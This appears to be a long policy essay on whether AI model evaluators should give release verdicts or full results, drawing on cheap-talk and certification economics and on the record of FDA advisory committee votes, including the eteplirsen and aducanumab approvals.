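The committee had seen expensive studies of questions that few people were asking. The Environmental Protection Agency had spent $6 million reassessing dioxin, but a town deciding whether to accept a waste incinerator also had to consider many other chemicals, and perhaps whether it already had more than its share of toxic sites. The government had spent billions of dollars studying whether a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would leak. But many opponents wanted to know why the country needed a permanent store yet,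 and why it should be in a state with no nuclear power plants.

A dispute in East Liverpool, Ohio, is a closer parallel to AI testing. Officials planned to wait for test burns at a new hazardous waste incinerator before completing the risk analysis. Some people feared that the government would then be unable to refuse the plant, whatever the tests found, because so much money had been spent on it. An evaluator that first sees a model shortly before launch may have the same problem. For testing to influence the decision, the developer and the evaluator need to agree early on which options are still open.

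The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) kept the 1983 concepts but placed them in a broader framework for making decisions. The EPA was struggling to keep up with demand for risk assessments, and the National Academies said decisions that relied on them had become "bogged down". The Council had previously focused mostly on improving the assessments and paid little attention to the decisions they would inform. Abt, Rodricks and colleagues (2010) wrote that the new report aimed to improve the technical analysis and make assessments more useful to risk managers.

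The 2009 framework covers the options for managing a risk as well as the risk itself. From the start, an AI evaluator following it would compare release with safeguards, release without them, and delay. An evaluator that asked only whether the model was dangerous might never collect the evidence needed to fill in the middle row of the table above.

### What an evaluator can leave to others

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, does not recommend policy. That rule makes sense for a review that covers a whole technology and is written for many governments with different values and exposure to the risks. The review is in the same position as Jeffrey's laboratory, which does not know whether a doctor or a vet will use the vaccine.

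An evaluator testing one model before one launch usually knows who will make the decision and what the options are. Jeffrey's objection to a single verdict is weaker here, and he accepted that a scientist could avoid the conflict by making a separate decision for each use. Betz's democratic objection still applies, since nobody has authorised the evaluator to decide how bad a catastrophe would be or how much risk the public should bear.

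The evaluator could still make a release recommendation by applying a risk limit set by someone else. If a legislature or regulator had set the highest acceptable probability at 0.4 per cent, an evaluator that estimated 1 per cent could advise against release without adding its own view of acceptable risk. The philosophers' criticism does not rule out this part of the separation, in which the evaluator is responsible for its estimate and whoever set the limit is responsible for the limit.

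Even a report that gives only test scores reflects judgments about risk, because the evaluator has to choose which harms to test for, how much effort to put into testing and when to stop. Readers may not notice these choices unless the report explains them. Setting the choices in advance and letting people outside the developer comment on them would do more to limit the influence of the evaluator's values than removing the recommendation would.

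A limit of 0.4 per cent is also of little use while nobody can estimate p reliably. Developers and regulators have to set limits in terms that an evaluator can measure, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completes. Someone then has to decide what score corresponds to an unacceptable chance of catastrophe, which requires both an evaluator's technical knowledge and the authority to say how much risk is too much.

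## How much does a verdict tell the reader compared with full results?

A minister who reads "delay this model" has to guess how much of the advice comes from the test results and how much from the evaluator's caution. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s. They found that when readers cannot check an expert's advice, even a small difference between what the expert and the reader want can remove most of the detail from the advice, even if both know about the difference.

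### An evaluator that is slightly too cautious

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses an expert who has information that a decision-maker needs, but whose preferred decision differs somewhat from the decision-maker's. The expert can send any message without penalty and the decision-maker cannot verify it, so economists call it cheap talk.

Suppose a decision-maker must choose how strict a model's safeguards should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best strictness for the decision-maker is θ, and at first they think every value is equally likely. The evaluator tests the model and learns θ exactly. The decision-maker then chooses a strictness, a, and suffers a loss of (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The evaluator's loss is (a − θ − b)², where b is its bias, the extra strictness it would like. The decision-maker knows that b is 0.1.

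Without advice, the decision-maker does best to choose 0.5, and its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The evaluator cannot improve on this by reporting θ. If the decision-maker believed every number, an evaluator that had found 0.4 would say 0.5 and get the safeguards it wanted. The decision-maker could learn to subtract 0.1, but the evaluator would then say 0.6.

Vaguer advice can be credible. Suppose the evaluator says "light" if θ is below some dividing line, t, and "strict" if it is above. After "light", the decision-maker knows only that θ is between 0 and t, so it chooses the midpoint, t/2. After "strict", it chooses (1 + t)/2. The evaluator will use the two words honestly only if, when θ is exactly t, it doesn't care which one it says. Its preferred strictness, t + 0.1, must therefore be halfway between the decision-maker's two choices:

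t + 0.1 = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = ¼ + t/2

This gives t = 0.3. The decision-maker chooses a strictness of 0.15 after a "light" verdict and 0.65 after a "strict" one. An evaluator that finds θ = 0.25 prefers 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

A third message would not be credible. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) shows that each interval must be 4b (here, 0.4) wider than the one below it. Three intervals would need a total width of more than 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long.

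θ falls in an interval of width w with probability w, and the decision-maker's expected squared error within that interval is w²/12. Across the two intervals, the expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. That is much lower than with no advice, but the evaluator knew θ exactly and could convey only whether it was above or below 0.3.

This hurts the evaluator too. Its expected loss is about 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if the evaluator could commit to telling the truth. An honest evaluator with a reputation for caution therefore has a selfish reason to want outsiders to check its work.

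A cautious evaluator is more credible when it compares dangers. Wolitzky gives an example, from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods. The buyer has no reason to believe that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller wants to make a sale and doesn't care which good the buyer takes. This advice raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, if an evaluator wants stricter safeguards of every kind, a developer could still believe its advice to worry more about biology than about hacking.

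### When letting the evaluator decide beats asking for advice

If the evaluator could set the safeguards itself, even slightly above 1 on the scale, it would always choose θ + 0.1. The decision-maker's loss would then be 0.1², or 0.010, about a third of its loss with advice. Dessein proved more generally in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that a decision-maker does better to delegate than to ask for advice if the expert's bias is small compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty.

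Delegation costs the decision-maker b², which becomes tiny as b gets smaller. The loss from vague advice shrinks much more slowly.

| Evaluator's bias (b) | Credible messages | Decision-maker's loss with advice | Loss if the evaluator decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| **0.05** | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| **0.1** | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| **0.2** | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
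| **0.3** | 1, which conveys nothing | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

In this example, advice becomes useless once the bias reaches 0.25, and delegation becomes worse than no advice once the bias reaches about 0.29. The decision-maker can also limit what it delegates. If it let the evaluator with a bias of 0.1 choose any strictness up to 0.9, its loss would fall to about 0.0087. According to Dessein, keeping a veto is usually a mistake unless the two sides' interests are extremely different.

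Taken literally, this result favors giving evaluators binding power instead of an advisory role, but it depends on a continuous range of options, and a release decision is often yes or no. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) found that with only two options, taking advice from a slightly biased expert leads to exactly the same decisions as letting the expert decide.

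Suppose a model's danger, d, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The decision-maker wants to withhold the model if d is above 0.7, while the evaluator would withhold it if d is above 0.6. A wrong decision, whether to release or to withhold, is worse in proportion to the distance between d and 0.7. If the evaluator says "withhold" whenever d is above 0.6, the decision-maker who hears this expects d to be 0.8 on average and follows the advice. It therefore withholds a model whose danger is 0.65, which it would have released if it had known d.

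If the evaluator's limit were 0.3 instead, a "withhold" verdict would mean an average danger of only 0.65. The decision-maker would ignore the advice and release every model, and would still be better off than if it let such a cautious evaluator decide.

Garfagnini and colleagues also showed that the expert in their setting gains nothing by sending more than two messages. So for one reader with one yes-or-no decision, a one-word verdict can be as useful as a long report that nobody can check. This doesn't hold when readers have different limits, as Jeffrey's doctor and vet do.

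Advice is better than delegation if the decision-maker has its own evidence. A developer may know about a new safeguard that the evaluator never tested, and a minister may have intelligence about a rival model. Garfagnini and colleagues found that such a decision-maker follows the advice when its evidence is inconclusive and overrules it when that evidence is strong.

Evaluators also choose what to test, whereas Crawford and Sobel's expert already knows the answer. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who chooses what to learn. An expert who makes the decision learns which action is best for itself. An expert who can only advise may instead seek information that is equally useful to both sides, because the decision-maker would discount anything else. In those cases, advice works better than letting the expert decide. An evaluator that had to persuade a sceptical developer might choose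 tests that the developer also thought relevant.

Keeping the final decision may protect the decision-maker less than it seems. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) analysed decisions with many possible actions and many unknowns, and identified an outcome in which the decision-maker takes exactly the action the expert would have chosen with full authority. A minister who cannot judge alternatives to an evaluator's recommendation would be in much the same position.

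People may also be more honest than the theory predicts. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which a manager had to choose one of three projects and only a worker knew which was best. The two preferred the same project in three of four possible situations and had opposite preferences in the fourth. The manager could ask the worker for advice or let the worker choose, either from all three projects or from a shorter list.

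Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's, and distorted it when their interests conflicted. Their messages were more informative than simpler versions of the theory predicted, and managers often kept the decision for themselves. This is mildly encouraging for evaluators that only advise, although the workers risked much less than an evaluator that might lose access to the next model.

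### What changes when readers can check the results

Everything so far assumes that the reader can't verify what the expert says. But if the evaluator publishes the tasks, the set-up and the records of each attempt, others can check a score such as 18 out of 30 by recounting the successes or running the test again. The evaluator can still withhold the score, but it risks being caught if it invents one.

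Asseyer and Weksler trace the main result about such evidence to several economists, including Grossman and Milgrom, who each published on it in 1981. Suppose every model has a safety score between 0 and 1, all scores are equally likely, and developers can publish their scores or hide them but cannot change them. If every developer hid its score, customers would assume an average of 0.5, so developers with scores above 0.5 would publish. Customers would then assume that the silent ones averaged 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too. This continues until only developers with the lowest possible score have nothing to gain by publishing.

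Likewise, if an evaluator known to prefer strict safeguards withheld a result, a sceptical reader would assume that the model had turned out to be harmless.

Checkable results only partly solve the problem of evaluator bias. A reader can recount a score of 18, but someone must still judge what level of safeguards that score calls for. The reader can't check that judgment by recounting, so the evaluator's bias of 0.1 can still affect it.

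The argument also fails if readers don't know whether a result exists. Suppose only half of the developers have tested their models, regardless of how safe the models are, and customers cannot tell which half. A developer with a poor score can then pretend to be untested. Let x be the score that customers assume for a silent developer. Those with scores below x will hide, and x must equal the average of everyone who is silent:

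x = (½ × ½ + ½ × x × x/2) / (½ + ½ × x)

The solution is about 0.41, so every tested developer scoring below that stays silent. Two rules from earlier proposals make it harder to stay silent. Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, and the European Code of Practice requires a developer to justify not using an outside evaluator.

Selective reporting can also mislead readers even when every published number is true. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50 per cent. If an evaluator ran five batches of 30 tasks and published only the highest score, that score would be at least 18 out of 30 about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a single batch. A developer that wanted its model to look harmless could publish the lowest score instead. Readers can guard against this only if the evaluator announces beforehand how many batches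 it will run, or publishes all of them.

Evaluators may have good reasons to keep their test sets secret, but if nobody outside can see whether the tasks were hard, a score like "18 of 30" becomes closer to a claim readers have to take on trust.

A score on secret tasks need not be entirely cheap talk. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies experts who can lie, but at a cost, and Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof report his finding that such costs can make advice more informative. Letting a second evaluator see the secret tasks and rerun a sample would create such a cost, because the second evaluator could expose a false score.

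### Two reasons to publish only a pass

Some certifiers measure quality precisely but tell the public only that a product passed. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows why a profit-seeking certifier with no competitors might do this.

Suppose product quality is evenly spread from 0 to 1, buyers pay whatever quality they expect, and a certifier passes everyone except the very worst sellers. Buyers then expect a quality of about 0.5 from a certified product and almost 0 from an uncertified one, so nearly every seller will pay up to 0.5 for a certificate. The certifier makes a large profit, but buyers learn almost nothing. If it published exact scores instead, it would do best to charge 0.25. At half the fee, and with only the better half of sellers paying, it would earn a quarter as much.

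*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) reaches a much more favorable conclusion about certifiers by assuming a different motive. Its certifier makes no profit and wants only to inform the public. Taking part is voluntary but takes each seller some time and trouble. A seller with a mediocre product won't go to that trouble to be graded mediocre, but may do so for a pass that it shares with better sellers.

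Suppose c is 0.4. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only sellers with quality above 0.8 take part, and the public's average squared error is about 0.043. With a pass mark of 0.5, all sellers above 0.5 take part and the error falls to about 0.021. The error is lower still, about 0.011, if the certifier gives a plain pass between 0.4 and 0.8 and publishes exact scores above 0.8.

The advantage of a simple pass over exact scores depends on c, the cost of testing. If c is only 0.1, the error is below 0.001 with exact scores but 0.021 with a pass mark of 0.5. Harbaugh and Rasmusen proved that some grouping of scores always beats publishing every score exactly, but as the cost approaches zero, the best scheme groups hardly any scores. An evaluator that made testing cheaper for developers could therefore publish more detail without discouraging them from taking part.

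Their explanation fits the labels certifiers use. Of 174 voluntary environmental labels in developed countries, only 5 gave exact scores or more than a few grades, whereas all 5 mandatory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the expected energy cost. The Federal Trade Commission kept EnergyGuide that way after finding that consumers learned most from exact figures.

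A bare pass looks the same whether the certifier issues it for profit or to persuade more sellers to take part, so readers can learn more if they also know the pass mark. Lizzeri's certifier fails almost nobody, while the pass mark in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's example has to be high enough to separate good products from poor ones. An evaluator could help readers tell which kind of pass it issues by publishing how many models it has failed.

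### How far these theories fit model testing

Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that participation is voluntary, which fits most frontier testing well. Most evaluators need developers to cooperate, and a developer that takes part uses staff time and risks an embarrassing report. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's theory also implies that evaluators should publish more detail when they don't need the developer's permission, as with models whose weights anyone can download.

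But the theory doesn't show that evaluators must withhold scores to keep developers' cooperation. UK AISI published exact success rates for Claude Mythos Preview, and METR has published time horizons for several OpenAI models. Developers have continued to work with both, although some of METR's reports needed OpenAI's approval before publication.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen's other assumptions fit frontier AI badly. They assume that sellers know the quality of their own products and that the certifier measures it perfectly, but developers of frontier models often learn about problems from the testers, and the testers may miss an ability altogether. They also assume that customers think less of a product nobody has certified. If hospitals and banks don't notice that a model has had no outside test, its developer loses nothing by refusing one, however lenient the grading.

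Harbaugh and Rasmusen judge a grading scheme by the average squared error of the public's estimates. That is a poor measure when one model could cause a catastrophe, because a pass grade may make most estimates more accurate while leaving readers unable to tell which model is barely acceptable. A single pass mark also cannot suit all readers when their decisions change at different probabilities of harm.

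The profit motive Lizzeri describes could apply to evaluators that developers commission and pay, but it doesn't apply to UK AISI, which taxpayers fund, or to METR, which accepts no payment for evaluations. Paid evaluators rarely have a monopoly, and Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But a developer that can choose its evaluator may prefer a lenient one, and critics blame the same problem for inflated credit ratings.

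Lizzeri's result also changes if sellers can improve their products. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) explains that buyers then need some information about quality, because otherwise no seller would gain by improving it. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) found that the certifier might then disclose everything or only part of what it knows, and that quality would be higher than without a certifier. AI developers are closer to this case, because they decide how much to spend on safeguards. If every adequate model received the same pass, a developer would have little commercial reason to make its safeguards better than adequate.

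Harbaugh and Rasmusen's reason for withholding detail doesn't apply where testing is compulsory. The European AI Office can demand access to a model, so it doesn't need to offer developers vague grades in return for cooperation. It may still have to keep dangerous tasks and trade secrets out of public reports, but that only justifies removing those details, not replacing the results with a pass.

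## What happened when drug regulators' advisers voted on approval?

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Before deciding, the FDA may ask a committee of outside experts to examine the evidence and vote in public, but it does not have to follow the vote. Researchers have compared hundreds of these votes with the agency's decisions. Few other fields have such a long record of how a decision-maker treats non-binding advice on releasing a product.

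### How a committee reaches a vote

The committees took their present form under a 1972 law on the government's use of outside experts. The FDA ordinarily appoints nine standing members to each committee, including the chair, for terms of up to four years. Most are physicians, statisticians or other scientists. Many committees also have consumer and patient representatives, and an industry representative may speak but not vote. When the standing members lack expertise in a disease, the agency can add temporary members, so it has some influence over who considers a given drug.

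The FDA also decides whether to hold a vote, a choice usually made by the director of the division reviewing the product. Most drugs never go to a committee, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Officials tend to call a meeting when a drug is an important new type, when patients badly want a product that may do little for them, or when the agency's staff disagree.

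Members receive briefing documents in advance. At the meeting, the company (the "sponsor") presents its case, FDA reviewers present theirs, and members question both. Patients, doctors and campaigners can speak at an open hearing. The sponsor and the FDA may contradict each other. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *This Week at FDA* that in July 2026 the FDA wrote in its briefing documents that a cell therapy for muscular dystrophy had missed the main goals of its trial, and that the sponsor disputed this.

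The FDA normally writes the question its advisers vote on. In *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), the agency advises its staff to avoid leading questions and double negatives, and to clear up any confusion about the question's meaning before the vote begins. A chair who wants to ask the members a different question should first check with an FDA official. Advisers therefore have limited control over the question, though they can answer it as they like.

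The advisers' vote does not bind the FDA because Congress gave the decision to the agency. Under the statute, which *FDA AdComm Approvability Recommendation Voting* (2019) quotes, the drug panels are to provide "expert scientific advice and recommendations", including on approval. The EU's scientific panel on AI also only advises, although it can send an alert without being asked.

### Does the drug work, and should the FDA approve it?

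These are different questions, and the FDA has put both to its committees. The first is whether the trials have shown that the drug is effective. Answering it still takes judgment about how much proof is enough, for the reasons Rudner gave. But a member who votes on approval also has to weigh the drug's benefits against its side effects and consider what else patients could take. A member might think the evidence is weak and still vote to approve a drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment.

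If a similar committee reviewed the AI model that completed 18 of 30 hacking tasks, it could vote on whether the results show that the model can break into weakly defended company networks, or on whether the developer should delay the launch. A member who votes yes on the first question might still vote no on the second because a rival already sells an equally capable model.

Some FDA questions fall between the two. For the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, officials asked whether approval should wait for the results of a further trial. Both committees said it should, but the FDA approved both drugs before the results arrived. Advisers also voted to delay a decision on a new use of a third cancer drug, pembrolizumab. The FDA waited that time, but it never called the committee back to review the new results.

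Coding all of these as votes "against approval" loses some of what the members meant. Audrey Zhang, who studied the votes, told Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, that reducing each meeting to one yes-or-no question misses the hesitation members express along with their votes.

### Why members stopped voting in turn

In many meetings, committee members used to vote one after another. In its 2008 guidance, the FDA recommended that they vote at the same time, by raising hands, holding up cards or marking ballots. The agency worried that early votes would sway later ones, especially in front of an audience with strong feelings about the drug. A remark halfway through the voting could also change how the remaining members understood the question.

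Advisers vote without seeing one another's votes, but the agency rejected secret ballots. An official reads each adviser's name and vote into the public record, and advisers may then explain their votes.

Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change as a natural experiment to compare votes on new drugs under the two procedures. They estimated that about half of the panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes went the other way. Most of them never had to choose, because the earlier votes agreed with their assessment or were too mixed to sway them. On average, about 9 per cent of the votes cast in sequence were herd votes. That is enough to change a close result, although the estimate depends on their model of what members privately believed.

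Simultaneous voting does not remove the influence of the discussion beforehand. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings of a heart-device panel between 1997 and 2005 at which members disagreed. Members whose seats put them later in the speaking order were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everybody voted at once. This suggests that an expert's vote depends on more than the data, though simple herding does not explain the pattern, since it would pull later speakers towards the majority.

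### How often the FDA followed the vote

Two studies give what look like opposite answers about the direction in which the agency departs from its advisers.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which advisers voted on drugs or medical devices. The FDA departed from its advisers' recommendation 22 per cent of the time. In three quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than they were, for example by being less willing to approve a product or a new use. Brennan reports 62 stricter decisions and 21 looser ones.

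*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 advisory committee meetings from 2010 to 2021, all on prescription drugs. It found that the FDA was more likely to approve a drug after a negative vote than to reject one after a positive vote.

Most of the contradiction disappears once the length of the follow-up is taken into account. Of the 48 new products that the FDA had refused against its advisers' wishes in the earlier study, 29 later won approval. Daval and colleagues counted their votes on new drugs twice, one year after each vote and again in November 2022:

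| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA approved within a year | FDA approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **For approval** | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| **Against approval** | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The totals in the last column are smaller because the researchers left out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug had replaced. After one year, the agency had refused or delayed approval against the committee's advice 22 times and granted it against that advice 8 times, so it looked stricter than its advisers, as in the earlier study. By 2022 it looked more lenient, with 5 drugs still unapproved after a positive vote and 20 approved after a negative one.

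Many of those 20 approvals therefore did not really overrule the advisers. Where the FDA eventually approved a drug, the median wait was 74 days after a vote in favour and 700 days after a vote against, which is long enough for a company to run another trial. But the agency rarely asked the advisers about the new evidence. When it did, six committees that had voted no changed their minds, and the FDA approved all six drugs. Similarly, after Apollo advised against releasing the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed the model and Apollo never retested it.

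Overall, the FDA's decisions on new drugs matched 88 per cent of the votes. Committees mostly vote yes, so an agency that ignored its advisers and approved every drug would still have matched 71 per cent. A match also does not show that the vote changed the decision. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may have persuaded the FDA, predicted what it was going to do anyway, or sat on a committee that officials had arranged to get the answer they wanted.

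Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to depart from a divided committee than from a united one, which suggests that officials pay attention to more than the verdict. Votes of 7 to 6 and 13 to 0 against approval are both a "no", but the agency can see from the count how contestable the "no" is. An AI evaluator that publishes one agreed recommendation leaves out this information.

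Advice about drugs already on sale had less effect in the earlier study. The FDA departed from its advisers' recommendations after 13 of 27 meetings on safety measures such as new warning labels or withdrawals. In 12 of those 13 cases, it had not taken the recommended measure within a year. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA agreed with its advisers much more often, on 23 of 26 safety votes, but they followed decisions for longer and did not count devices. If the earlier figures are right, advisers have more influence over a product before launch than afterward, when the company has customers to lose.

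### Members who had worked for the company

Federal rules bar committee members from meetings that could affect their financial interests. The FDA checks each member's disclosure form and can grant waivers. In *FDA Advisory Committees* (March 2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked the FDA to be more open about how it makes these decisions.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) provides the best evidence on whether such ties affect votes. Pham-Kanter used the disclosed interests and voting records of 1,379 members, who cast 15,739 votes at 379 drug committee meetings from 1997 to 2011. She used models to compare members who had financial ties with members who had none.

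Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members with no ties. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high. If members with no ties voted for the sponsor 60 per cent of the time, those two groups would do so about 69 per cent and 88 per cent of the time. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote detectably differently from members with no ties.

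The study cannot show that the money changed anyone's mind, because a company may hire scientists who already believe in its approach. But it suggests that an expert who works for several rivals is less of a concern than one who works for a single firm. The 2019 study is somewhat reassuring because it found no link between members' conflicts of interest and whether the FDA and the committee disagreed.

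Patient and consumer representatives have received less scrutiny. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) notes that some are active in advocacy groups that drug companies fund. A ban on personal payments would not cover these ties.

### Eteplirsen, 2016

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that weakens boys' muscles and usually kills them as young adults. Patients lack a protein called dystrophin. Sarepta Therapeutics developed eteplirsen to help some patients make a shortened form of the protein, and asked for approval based largely on a study of 12 boys. It compared them with records of untreated patients from outside the study.

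In April 2016 the committee heard from dozens of patients, parents and doctors, many of whom said the drug was working. It then voted 7 to 3, with 3 abstentions, that the study had not shown that eteplirsen was effective. The other main question concerned accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant when a drug changes a substitute measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. Members voted 7 to 6 that Sarepta had not shown that the drug raised dystrophin enough to meet the "reasonably likely" standard.

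The agency's own reviewers agreed with the majority. Treated boys had on average less than 1 per cent of the normal amount of dystrophin. But Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided the increase in dystrophin was enough and overruled them. Ellis Unger, a senior official in the centre, appealed against her decision. The commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA granted accelerated approval that September.

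No committee members resigned in protest. The agency published the internal memos, so outsiders could read Unger's objections alongside Woodcock's reasons. Brennan describes an uproar, but it did not change the outcome. Eteplirsen stayed on sale in the United States at several hundred thousand dollars a year for a typical patient, while Sarepta's confirmatory trial ran years late. European regulators refused to approve the drug in 2018.

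### Aducanumab, 2020–2021

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an Alzheimer's drug that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. When Biogen later analysed fuller data, one trial showed a slightly slower decline in patients on the high dose, but the other, which had the same design, showed no benefit.

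Senior FDA reviewers thought the successful trial was persuasive, and the agency wrote a briefing document with Biogen for the advisers. The FDA's statistical reviewer disagreed, and the briefing package included his analysis. In November 2020 officials asked the advisers whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked, given the rest of the data. Ten voted no, one was uncertain, and none voted yes.

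In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, on different grounds. It granted accelerated approval because aducanumab reduced amyloid, and the agency considered that reduction reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The committee had never voted on that rationale. At the meeting, FDA staff had said they were not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit.

The FDA found another legal route to approval and did not ask the advisers about it, so technically it did not contradict their answer. A vote on approval itself would have been harder to bypass, although the FDA could still have overruled it.

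Three committee members resigned within days. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, who later co-wrote the 2023 study of committee votes, called the approval decision probably the worst in recent American history. Woodcock, by then the acting commissioner, asked the health department's inspector general to investigate the agency's contacts with Biogen. Staff of two House committees also investigated and reported in December 2022 that the approval process had been "rife with irregularities". They criticised the joint briefing document and the late switch to accelerated approval.

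Biogen first priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year, then halved the price when sales were poor. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials. Biogen gave up on aducanumab in 2024, saying it wanted to concentrate on a newer Alzheimer's drug. It also ended the trial meant to confirm aducanumab's benefit, so that trial will not show whether the advisers were right.

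### Did the votes restrain the agency?

Neither vote stopped an approval. There is stronger evidence that negative votes hold back approvals in the wider figures, where only 8 of 66 drugs were approved within a year of one. But the agency's staff often share the committee's doubts, and some of those drugs would have had to wait anyway.

The aducanumab vote did expose the agency to criticism. Critics could cite the 10–0 count, and the resignations attracted attention partly because the members had already put their views on record. It is less clear how much the vote hurt the drug, because Medicare reviewed the evidence itself and doctors could see that one trial had failed. With eteplirsen, the published memos revealed more than the 7–6 vote did, and the drug kept its approval.

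The FDA can also avoid public scrutiny by not consulting a committee. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in both 2020 and 2021. An earlier study they cite found that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from over half in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2021. Most of that fall came before aducanumab, so embarrassment over that drug cannot explain most of it. Daval and colleagues suggest that the cost of meetings, the pandemic or greater reliance on internal reviews may have contributed. A recent literature review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, interprets the same findings less charitably, concluding that the FDA uses committees to gain legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before controversial reversals to protect its reputation.

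A public vote therefore gives an agency a reason to explain itself and a reason to hold fewer votes. A developer that invites an evaluator to test its model would likewise have a reason to explain itself and a reason to seek fewer recommendations, and it could withdraw the invitation without notifying anyone.

### Califf's objection to "gladiator votes"

Califf returned as FDA commissioner in 2022. The following February he told an industry meeting that committees did not exist to produce "gladiator votes". He wanted their advice, but thought that full-time civil servants should decide on approval and that whether to approve a drug was not the best question to ask advisers. His view is close to the argument for having AI evaluators only report findings. The public also learns little from a headline that the FDA defied its experts if those experts were divided or were answering a narrower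 question.

Non-voting meetings let the FDA hear advisers' views on how to regulate a type of product before companies apply, according to AgencyIQ, a regulatory news service. In 2011 the FDA held 14 drug committee meetings with no vote on a regulatory decision.

Public Citizen, a consumer group that often testifies at the meetings, replied in Worst Pills, Best Pills' *FDA Advisory Committees* (2024) that without a vote, the FDA or the company could more easily claim that a long discussion supported whatever it wanted to do. It added that a vote makes the agency more likely to explain in public why it disagreed. The aducanumab case supports the first point, because a transcript full of doubts would have been much easier to play down than a count with no yes votes.

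The two positions can be partly reconciled. A committee could vote on whether the evidence shows a benefit, then discuss approval without voting on it. That would clearly record the experts' view of the facts and leave the trade-offs to officials. It would also leave open the route the FDA took in 2021.

### The attempt to stop, and the return of the votes

The Trump administration went further than Califf. In April 2025 the new commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that drug company employees would no longer serve as official committee members where the law allowed the FDA to exclude them. These industry representatives had no vote, so the change mainly removed them from the discussion. In September George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, said he wanted to "get away" from meetings on individual drugs, which he called redundant and a lot of work for the agency and the company. He preferred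 to ask committees general questions, such as which outcomes a muscular dystrophy trial should measure.

Tidmarsh argued that the public would lose little because the FDA had begun publishing its letters explaining why it rejected a drug. Several critics told KFF Health News that the letters were no substitute for committee meetings. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, pointed out that people read a rejection letter after the agency has made its decision, whereas they can give their views at a committee meeting beforehand. Califf also defended the meetings, despite his doubts about voting, because outside experts help FDA staff before they decide.

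A published rejection letter also does nothing for the cases in which outsiders most want an explanation. Both eteplirsen and aducanumab were approvals.

The FDA held seven advisory committee meetings in 2025, none of them late in the year. It went against its advisers after three of the seven (43 per cent), compared with 16 per cent from 2020 to 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. With so few meetings, the increase could be due to chance. If the true rate were still 16 per cent, three or more disagreements in seven would happen about 9 per cent of the time.

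Makary also held panels of scientists he had picked. One discussed hormone treatment for menopause, which carried a safety warning he wanted to remove. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research group and attended the panel, said the public had no chance to review the materials or comment on them. Officials who dislike a committee's answers can replace it with one more likely to agree with them, and viewers may not notice the difference.

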